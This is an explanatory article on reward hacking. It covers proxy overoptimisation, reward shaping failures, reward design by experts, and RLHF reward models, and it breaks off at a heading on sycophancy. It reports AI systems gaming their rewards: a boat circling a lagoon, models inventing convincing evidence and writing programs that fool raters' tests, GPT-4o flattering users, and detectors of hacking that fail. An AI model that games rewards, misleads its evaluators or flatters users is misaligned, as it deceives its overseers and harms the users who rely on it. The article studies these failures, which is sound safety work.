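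Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79 per cent of unseen pairs of human-written stories. Nobody tested whether it agreed with readers about stories from heavily optimised models. If the gold judge and the proxy both overrate ornate prose, both scores can rise while readers enjoy the stories less. A falling gold score could also be due to the gold judge's mistakes.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) offers a way to connect such curves to human ratings, at least near the starting policy. It proves that for a small KL divergence K, when optimisation favours answers exponentially by proxy score,

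change in true value ≈ √2 × (Cov / σ) × √K + cK.

Cov is the covariance between the proxy and the true value under the starting policy, and σ is the proxy's standard deviation. If the proxy and the true value each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the first term predicts a gain of 0.5 at K = 0.5. The constant c bends the curve, and for a proxy with symmetrically distributed scores, it is negative if answers with extreme scores, high or low, tend to be worse than average. Designers could estimate these quantities before training by having people rate ordinary answers, but the formula doesn't extend to policies far from the starting policy.

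Tasks with checkable answers provide evidence without a gold model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate rewards for searching, citing sources and following a format. Its reward stood near 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that two models began cheating as their true reward levelled off, and two others as theirs dropped. These measures capture only part of what makes an answer good, but they confirm that the divergence isn't only a product of synthetic judges.

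### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak. In Raychev and colleagues' run, that would have kept the rating at 803. The proxy can't show when to stop, though. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes runs that look healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while separate evaluations peak and then decline. Early stopping therefore needs a second measure, and it still fails if a sudden drop happens between two checks. Using the second measure to choose among many versions of a system also optimises for that measure.

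Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests setting the limit in advance, with the permitted KL growing as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would then allow about 2.3 more units of KL. The theory assumes normally distributed gold scores and includes an unknown factor for how much comparisons on one prompt help with others, so it is more useful for working out how the limit should grow than where to set it.

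A KL penalty discourages a system from moving far from a reference policy during training. The system maximises the average proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence from that policy, so a larger λ keeps it closer. Gao and colleagues tried several penalties and found that none improved the gold score at a given KL. The penalty only made training settle earlier, as early stopping would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

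A KL penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose errors follow the 1/x³ rule from the earlier example. A policy could leave 99.9 per cent of its answers as they were and draw the other 0.1 per cent from answers with errors above a million. The KL would be only about 0.03, but the average proxy score would rise by about 1,500. If proxy scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL could raise the average by no more than 0.26. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy could therefore gain an enormous reward for no real improvement and incur almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores, so this danger may not apply to every learned reward.

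The distance between a policy's actions and those of a trusted policy is also an unreliable sign of harm. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that use this distance to identify hacking, and scored each by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 88.9 per cent on a traffic task but only 45.2 per cent on the pandemic task, and all three detectors in the main comparison fell below 60 per cent on at least one task.

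Designers can also replace the reward model during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes α and β stay the same in every round.

### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately. Designers can make the reward pessimistic by taking the ensemble's lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from its average. Suppose three reward models score one answer 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 9 and 2. Both answers average 7, but the first ranks higher when only the lowest scores count, by 7 to 2. A policy that exploits one model's mistake therefore gains nothing unless the other models make the same mistake.

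But if all three models give a fabricated citation 9, the average and the lowest score are both 9, and the ensemble offers no protection. Models trained on the same comparisons, or built from the same language model, are likely to share some errors. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles and pessimistic rewards among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation. They cite a study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who state in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

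Pessimism can also penalise good work that is unfamiliar. A proof as unusual as Szemerédi's might get very different scores from the reward models, and taking the lowest score would then favour something more conventional.

### Sampling from good options

Choosing the option with the highest proxy score gives the proxy's largest errors the most influence. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, which picks at random from the top share q of a reference policy's options, ranked by the proxy. With q = 10 per cent, no option becomes more than ten times as likely as under the reference policy. If the reference policy caused a disaster once in a million times, the new policy would do so at most once in 100,000, even if the proxy gave disasters its highest score.

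Optimising the proxy less strongly can also improve ordinary results. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, picking at random from roughly the top 10 per cent of candidates would do much better on average than picking from the top 0.1 per cent.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it can make any answer at most n times as likely. Gao and colleagues' results show that the gold score can still fall, so this limit is only a weak guarantee of ordinary quality.

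Quantilisation works badly if the reference policy is dangerous or almost never produces a good answer. The guarantee also weakens when a system applies the method separately to each step. Over 20 steps with q = 10 per cent, a sequence of actions could become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy. Applying the method to whole plans avoids this, but requires generating and scoring many complete plans.

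### Limits on the states visited

A small change in actions can lead to a very different situation. A coding agent might behave like its reference policy in 99 commands out of 100 but use the other to switch off the error log. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, who define reward hacking by comparison with a reference policy, therefore propose limiting how far a system departs from that policy in how often it visits each state and takes each action there.

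One measure of this change is χ², the average squared relative change in those frequencies. If half the reference policy's situations become 50 per cent more common and the other half 50 per cent less common, χ² is 0.25. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder then gives

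true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) / ρ.

With ρ = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.4, the true gain is at least 0.125. If χ² rises to 1 but the proxy gain rises only to 0.5, the bound falls to −0.125, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

This protection works even when the errors are heavy-tailed, as long as their variance is finite. But designers need to know ρ, so they have to measure the true reward for at least some of the reference policy's behaviour. A strict limit also excludes anything the reference policy never does. A Go program limited to the situations that human players reach might never have found a move like AlphaGo's move 37.

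### Discounting by uncertainty

Designers can also give a reward less weight wherever it seems unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures unreliability by combining disagreement among several estimates of an action's long-term value with disagreement among annotators. In tests on simple grid worlds with simulated annotators, the method reduced reward hacking by 93.6 per cent in the best case. It also kept safety violations near zero with up to 30 per cent noise in the annotations.

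The method assumes that large reward errors occur only where uncertainty is high. That is plausible for unfamiliar situations and conflicting ratings, but not for a mistake that everyone makes. The repair that lists only two years would pass the clinic's test suite on each of three runs, so the apparent uncertainty would be zero.

The form of the discount also matters, because multiplying every uncertain reward by a small number shrinks penalties too. An action with an uncertain reward of −10 might count as only −2, giving the system less reason to avoid it. Subtracting an amount for uncertainty would instead make that action less attractive.

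## What goes wrong when designers write the reward by hand?

The simplest reward to write is one given only for success. It matches the intended goal, but a system that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, as with the clinic's test suite. Designers call such a reward sparse. They usually add smaller rewards for signs of progress, a technique called reward shaping. Each added reward is a new proxy, and a system may learn to collect it without ever completing the task.

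### Stacking two bricks

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave a simulated robot arm 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward only for success, the arm could learn to grasp the brick and could learn to stack a brick already in its gripper, but it did not learn to do both in sequence. If random movements stacked the bricks once in a million attempts, a single robot working without a break would take about 87 days, on average, to earn its first reward.

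The researchers therefore wrote rewards for parts of the task.

| Situation | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Approaching the first brick | Rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| Fingers around the first brick's position | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carrying it towards the second brick | Rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

A robot arm rewarded only for grasping and stacking slowly learned to grasp. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made this much faster, but the arm still got no further than grasping. It learned the full task only when smoothly rising rewards were added as well.

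Several versions failed along the way. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made it unsuitable for stacking. In another, it kept hold of the brick because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. If 100 steps remain, holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, or 25 in total. Trying to stack it takes ten steps without reward, then earns 1 for each of the other 90 steps if the attempt works and nothing if it fails. An arm that succeeds one time in five averages 0.2 × 90 = 18, so it does better to hold on and never gets the practice that would make stacking worthwhile.

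*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known failure in which a robot arm was supposed to stack one brick on another. The reward depended on the height of the first brick's bottom face, so the arm flipped the brick over, which put that face on top without any lifting. A fuller description of success would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Designers can easily leave out these conditions because anyone who has stacked bricks takes them for granted.

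Popov and colleagues also found a way to keep the simple reward. They started attempts at random points along the path taken by a controller that could already do the task, so some attempts began just short of success. The arm then learned from the success reward alone, in the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 robots. This method avoids the risks of shaping but requires a person or program that can already demonstrate the task.

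### A boat and a bicycle

Designers sometimes use an existing measure as the reward instead of writing one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent rewarded for its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that pursuing a high score would lead the agent to finish the race. Instead, the trained agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly, while catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. On average, it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

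Krakovna and colleagues classify the points for hitting targets as a badly designed shaping reward. That classification makes sense if the goal is to finish the race, as it is for players, but OpenAI describes no separate reward for reaching the finish line. The score seems to have been the whole objective, in which case there was no correct reward for the targets to distort.

A simulated bicycle is a clearer case of shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted it to balance and reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. About half of each circle brought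 it nearer the goal and earned a reward, and the other half incurred no penalty.

Language models have shown a similar pattern. Rogero describes how OpenAI tried to give its models more personality by rewarding a "Nerdy" persona. Outputs that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures scored higher than similar outputs that didn't, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained newer models on those outputs, which strengthened the habit. The reward came from a trained model rather than a formula, but it too favored a sign of the quality the designers wanted.

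### Making loops worthless

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and the extra reward is the change in potential from one state to the next.

Suppose a bicycle starts five steps from its goal, reaching the goal is worth 10, there is no discounting, and an attempt lasts at most 100 steps. One designer adds 1 for every step towards the goal. Another sets the potential, Φ, to minus the number of steps between the bicycle and the goal, so it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. Each step forward then adds 1 and each step back subtracts 1.

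| Route | Success reward only | With 1 for each step forward | With the change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Forward and back 50 times | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The potential makes the loop worthless because all the intermediate terms cancel. Over a route through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

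This sum telescopes, so only the first and last states matter. A route that returns to its starting point therefore earns nothing extra, however long it is.

With a discount factor γ, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has to be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Without the γ, gaining 1 and losing it again a step later would be worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when γ = 0.9, so a loop would still pay a little. With it, the discounted sum is

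γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the attempt goes on. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in the same state, so adding it to their returns cannot change which policy is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task. Klassen adds that adding a potential-based reward also preserves nearly optimal policies.

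### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. If the original reward is the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon remains a good policy under any potential. A designer would first have to replace the score with a reward for finishing, and could then use distance along the course as the potential.

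If attempts have a time limit, the rider in the bicycle example can stop one step short of the goal, wait for time to run out, and still keep 4 points of extra reward. The designer can prevent this by counting the potential as 0 at the end of every attempt, wherever the bicycle is. Every route then earns exactly 5 extra points, and the straight route is again 10 points ahead of the others.

Designing a good potential also takes knowledge of the task. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) warn that a poorly designed one can hurt training, even though the best policy stays the same. In a maze, for example, a potential based on straight-line distance could lead a system into a dead end beside the exit, and the system may then take much longer to find the exit. Klassen notes that an ideal potential would equal the highest return available from each state. This would make learning easy, but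 a designer who knew those returns would already have solved most of the problem. Adamczyk and colleagues instead build the potential during training from the system's own estimates.

Many rewards that designers want to add cannot take this form. Suppose a self-driving car loses a point whenever it changes lane. If it moves out and back, it loses two points but ends in the lane where it started. With a potential, the car would have regained the first point when it moved back.

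### Rewards for driving

Penalties of this kind are common in published research. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They tried to reconstruct the full reward for ten of these papers, usually by writing to the researchers. They judged that 13 of the 19 clearly used shaping and two more arguably did, though they accept that this classification is partly subjective.

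The rewards encouraged cars to keep to the centre of the lane, overtake, stay further from other vehicles or steer straight, and one penalised changing lanes. These usually go with good driving, but not always. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a swerving driver in the next lane.

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function, and shaping without a safety guarantee is the first. The others are:

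- The reward ranks one trip above another when people agree that the second is better.
- It tolerates more risk than people would.
- It explicitly encourages some undesirable behaviour that trained systems show.
- It leaves out an outcome that matters.
- It counts the same outcome twice.
- The designers tuned it by trial and error to improve a system's performance.
- They have not fully described the problem, including the discount factor and when an attempt ends.

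A reward that fails any of the first four checks, including the one for shaping, has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning. Most or all of the rewards in the 19 papers failed each test in the first three checks.

Simple arithmetic can show how much crash risk a reward function allows. Suppose a reward gives 1 for a completed trip, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If the chance of a crash is p, driving is worth (1 − p) − 10p on average, which is positive whenever p is below 1 in 11. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked even if the car crashes on one trip in twelve, although the crash penalty is ten times the reward for a completed trip.

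Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes rather than ways of achieving them. If designers add shaping, they should define it separately and report the return both with and without it. Comparing the two can show when a system is raising the shaping reward at the expense of the true one.

Designers still have to state the outcomes, which is difficult. Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, manufacturers and regulators want different things from a car, and the right balance may vary between regions. Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how well a reward serves these groups. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers were still giving too little attention to reward design.

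Designers often respond to a loophole by adding a penalty, but the blog post *Reward Function Design* points out that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. The teacher in MacIntyre's chess example has the same problem with a child who is honest only when watched. The post's prediction of much more serious deception from advanced systems is far more speculative.

### Watching experts at work

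In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92 per cent said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. An expert typically writes a reward, trains a system, looks at what it does, then changes the reward and tries again.

Booth and colleagues studied what this process produces using a simple game on a small grid. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent's aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

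The researchers tested 5,196 such reward functions and ranked them by how long the trained agents went without hunger. When they changed the learning algorithm or its settings and ranked the functions again, the rankings were largely uncorrelated. Two of the rewards, for example, did badly with a discount factor of 0.99 but well with 0.8. A reward that works in one set of trials may therefore be overfitted to the algorithm the designer used.

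Tuning rewards by hand also makes algorithms harder to compare. If researchers tune a reward for their new method and then test an older method on the same reward, the new one may perform better only because the reward suits it.

Next, Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could for the game, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Of them, 68 per cent overfitted their reward to the algorithm and settings they had chosen. More seriously, 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended.

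The main reason was that experts tended to score how good each situation was, while the algorithm adds up the scores over time. In a simplified version of the game, each step might earn 1 for eating, 0.5 for drinking and 0 for walking, which ranks the three sensibly. If the agent can eat for ten steps before it has to walk six steps to the water, drink once and walk six steps back, it earns 10.5 points every 23 steps, or about 0.46 a step. It would earn more, 0.5 a step, by staying at the water and drinking without ever eating.

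A grid game is much simpler than most real tasks, so the 53 per cent figure does not measure how often professional projects fail. Experts working on a real product might have more time and better ways to test their reward. But they would have to choose far more than four numbers, and their mistakes would be harder to spot.

The results also don't rule out rewarding progress. Earlier researchers had found that one of the best rewards for a version of this game gave some credit for drinking. Judging a reward only by whether the latest training run went well is dangerous, because a change that speeds up learning can also lower the best result the system could reach.

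### Labels and loss functions

Designers make similar mistakes outside reinforcement learning when they choose what a model should predict or how to penalise its errors. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

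Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but the US health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one faces more barriers to care and so costs $5,000 a year while the other costs $8,000. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the $8,000 patient higher. More data or a better model would not correct this, because the error is using cost as the label. Obermeyer and colleagues found that labels closer to health itself reduced the disparity.

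An objective can also match the designers' priorities and still be a poor guide for learning. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The usual approach is to build that ratio into the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. They compared this with training a model on an unweighted loss and applying the ratio to its predictions afterwards.

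Unweighted training did better in every run and at every stage, even when both models were judged by the weighted loss. The same pattern appeared in a standard image-classification task.

Their explanation is that a model has to both learn how likely pneumonia is and choose what to report. The 99-to-1 weighting gives the right incentive for the choice but can weaken the incentive to learn. Under this weighting, the ideal prediction is 84 per cent for a patient with a 5 per cent chance of pneumonia, and 99 per cent for a patient with a 60 per cent chance. These two very different patients get similar predictions, so training rewards the model less for learning to tell them apart. If the model learns the ordinary probabilities first, a doctor can still apply the ratio afterwards and investigate anyone whose chance is above 1 per cent.

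Weighted losses have improved results on other benchmarks, so these two examples do not show that they are always a mistake. But the finding complicates the advice to train on exactly what people want. In both the pneumonia and brick-stacking cases, the most faithful statement of the goal was not the best training signal. However, Autor and colleagues could restore the true priorities after training with a simple calculation, whereas a policy trained on a bad shaping reward may need retraining.

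### Treating the reward as evidence

Since designers so often get rewards wrong, a system might do better not to take them literally. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the goal. The system assumes that the designer chose a reward that worked well in the situations they had in mind, and asks which goals would explain that choice:

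P(goal | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | goal, those situations) × P(goal).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(goal) is how probable each goal seemed before the system saw the reward.

Suppose an office robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for each metre it travels. Its designer tested it in a dry building. One day there is a puddle on the direct route, and the detour is four metres longer. The reward includes no penalty for puddles, so a robot that takes it literally will drive through the puddle rather than lose 4 points.

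With inverse reward design, the robot considers why the designer left puddles out of the reward. The test building had none, so a designer would have written the same reward whether they didn't mind puddles or thought driving through one was as bad as losing 20 points. The reward therefore gives no evidence either way. If the robot starts out treating the two possibilities as equally likely, driving through the puddle has an expected loss of 10 points and the detour loses only 4, so it goes round. The distance penalty, by contrast, affected the robot's route in the test building, so the designer would probably have noticed if it was badly wrong.

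The method depends on the robot recognising that a puddle is new and starting with reasonable probabilities. If the robot treats everything unfamiliar as potentially terrible, it may refuse useful routes. The method also assumes that the designer's reward produced good behaviour in the original situations. Booth and colleagues see their study as support for treating written rewards as observations about a goal, because experts did treat them that way. But more than half of those experts wrote a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in the game they were working on. A system would therefore need to allow for mistakes in familiar situations as well as omissions about new ones.

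Another approach is to help designers find their mistakes. Jerry He and Anca Dragan, whose work Booth and colleagues cite, developed a method that looks for environments in which a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. For the office robot, it might show a building with a puddle before the robot starts work. The designer can then say what should happen, so the robot doesn't have to guess.

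### Automating the trial and error

Designers can also have a language model write the reward function. Eureka, which researchers at Nvidia and several universities introduced in 2023, uses GPT-4 to write reward functions as code. The system trains a simulated robot on each one, measures how well the robot does the task, and gives GPT-4 the results so that it can write better versions. Experts usually work by the same trial and error, but Eureka runs many more trials.

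Automation makes it easier to try more rewards, but overfitting is still a risk. Booth and colleagues note that automated methods usually search for a good reward first, then hold it fixed while they improve other parts of the system. Their results suggest that it may be better to search for both together, since the best reward depends on the algorithm. Designers could also test the chosen reward by using it to train new systems with different algorithms and settings.

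Such a test would still depend on the measure of success. Eureka chooses between rewards using a separate task score, which people have to supply. If the score for a walking robot were just the distance it travelled, Eureka could select a reward that taught the robot to slide along the floor.

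## Do rewards learned from human judgement track quality or approval?

People can tell a robot that walks from one that slides along the floor, even if they can't write a formula that separates the two. Rewards learned from human judgement use this ability. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people to compare pairs of short clips, about 900 in all. The same method produced an early case of reward hacking, which Rogero mentions. A simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it instead, which fooled the person watching.

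Developers now use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models. Answers are harder to judge than backflips, because readers often can't tell whether an answer is true.

### From choices to a reward

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
2. Developers assume a formula that links choices to scores, usually the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

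   P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

3. They train a reward model to give scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
4. They train the language model to raise its score from the reward model, usually with a KL penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

Equal scores give a probability P of 50 per cent, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. Solving the formula for the gap gives log(P / (1 − P)). Suppose raters choose the more confident of two otherwise similar answers 60 per cent of the time. The reward model then learns to score the confident answer higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, whether or not it is right, because the model learns only from the raters' choices.

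Training can turn this mild preference into something the model does almost every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result that, under a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original model sounds confident half the time, a λ of 1 raises that share to 60 per cent, which matches the raters' preference. Weaker penalties raise it further, to 88 per cent when λ is 0.2 and 98 per cent when λ is 0.1.

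The effect on accuracy depends on how well raters recognise a correct answer. If they choose a correct answer over an incorrect one only 55 per cent of the time, being correct adds 0.20 to an answer's score. Assuming the effects of correctness and confidence add up, a confident mistake scores higher than a hesitant correct answer. If raters choose the correct answer 90 per cent of the time, being correct adds 2.20, and the hesitant correct answer scores well above the confident mistake.

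### Where the errors come from

A learned reward can be wrong for several reasons, which need different remedies.

- **Raters who cannot check the work.** A rater with three minutes might not notice that a repair to the clinic's form handles only two leap years. More choices from the same raters would repeat the mistake, so they need more time, expertise or help.
- **Raters with different standards.** If six raters in ten always prefer confident answers and four always prefer cautious ones, the pooled choices look the same as if every rater chose confidence 60 per cent of the time. Training then gives everyone the majority's style. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows in an economic model that RLHF helps when the objective is stable and the reward matches it. When people's objectives vary, concentrating on one weighting makes the system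 less adaptable. Designers could keep a record of who made each choice and model groups separately.
- **Features that accompany quality.** Careful answers are often longer and better formatted, so a reward model may give credit for length or formatting. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features", because they survive when a complex judgement becomes a single score. Comparing long wrong answers with short correct ones can help separate length from quality.
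- **Outputs unlike the data.** The reward model has to extrapolate when an answer differs from those that people compared, and heavy optimisation favours answers that it overrates. Fresh comparisons of the system's new outputs can correct some of these errors.

### Several rewards can fit the same choices

Even unlimited data from perfect raters would not fully determine the reward. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of its predictions. A choice between two answers shows which is better but not whether either is any good. This doesn't matter when training compares answers to the same prompt, but it does if designers treat the score as a grade, for example to decide whether an answer is good enough to send.

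A more harmful ambiguity arises when two features always occur together. Suppose that in every pair the correct answer is also the longer one, and raters choose it 80 per cent of the time. The gap in reward between the two answers should be log 4 (about 1.39), but at least three reward functions would produce that gap.

| What the reward pays for | Long, correct | Short, wrong | Long, wrong | Short, correct |
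|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Length | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Half for each | 1.39 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

All three rewards predict the recorded choices equally well. They differ only in how they score long wrong answers and short correct ones, which nobody compared. Training a system on the length reward does not encourage correct answers, but testing on more pairs of the same kind would not reveal this.

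### Answers that raters could not check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied raters with little time. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Before and after training, they compared people's verdicts on the models' output with the correct verdicts. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

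For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two learned rewards. One was learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate the raters, who in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program.

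| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The raters spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless. The question-answering model now invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the raters' own tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

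*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), a later critique, found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The reward model never received the passages that the questions were about. The training code also cut the passages so short that the language model lacked the information it needed for about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The model learned to be persuasive because it could hardly learn to answer correctly. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier research had also lacked the full text, but the critics point out that those judges had other aids.

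The critics then gave the language model and the reward model the full passage, used a newer language model and prompted it to reason before answering. In the one setting they tried, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They then hid the passage from the reward model again and shortened it for the language model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy hardly improved, but the reward hacking did not return. They did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model.

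Wen and colleagues' results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but better evidence of what happens when the reward cannot detect correctness. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters much less often when they were wrong.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, but in one benchmark the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements.

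### Rewards from users

Paid raters usually compare two answers while following instructions, while a user who clicks "thumbs up" judges a single answer, often one about their own beliefs or plans, and usually before finding out whether the advice was good. Engagement measures, such as how often someone returns, involve no explicit judgement.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

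A small change in weighting can make the total reward favour flattery over frankness. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If user ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. At 35 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05. Several changes that each seem harmless could together make the flattering answer score higher.

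OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But these tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they largely measured the kind of approval the new reward had trained the model to win. Some expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong.

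OpenAI did not separate the effects of the ratings and its other changes, so the incident can't show how much the ratings contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI still finds the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The ratings may be better for finding bad answers than for training a model to produce good ones.

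### A taste for goblins

OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" persona led its models to mention goblins, a harmless example of rewarding a feature that merely accompanies quality. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward tended to favour the answers with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked.

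The persona accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the persona, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the model wasn't using the persona. The company retired the persona in March 2026. By the time it found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

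OpenAI does not explain whether human choices shaped this reward, so we can learn little about raters from this case. But OpenAI took months to trace the cause, even though "goblin" is an easy word to count. A reward for unjustified confidence would be much harder to find.

### Sycophancy in newer models

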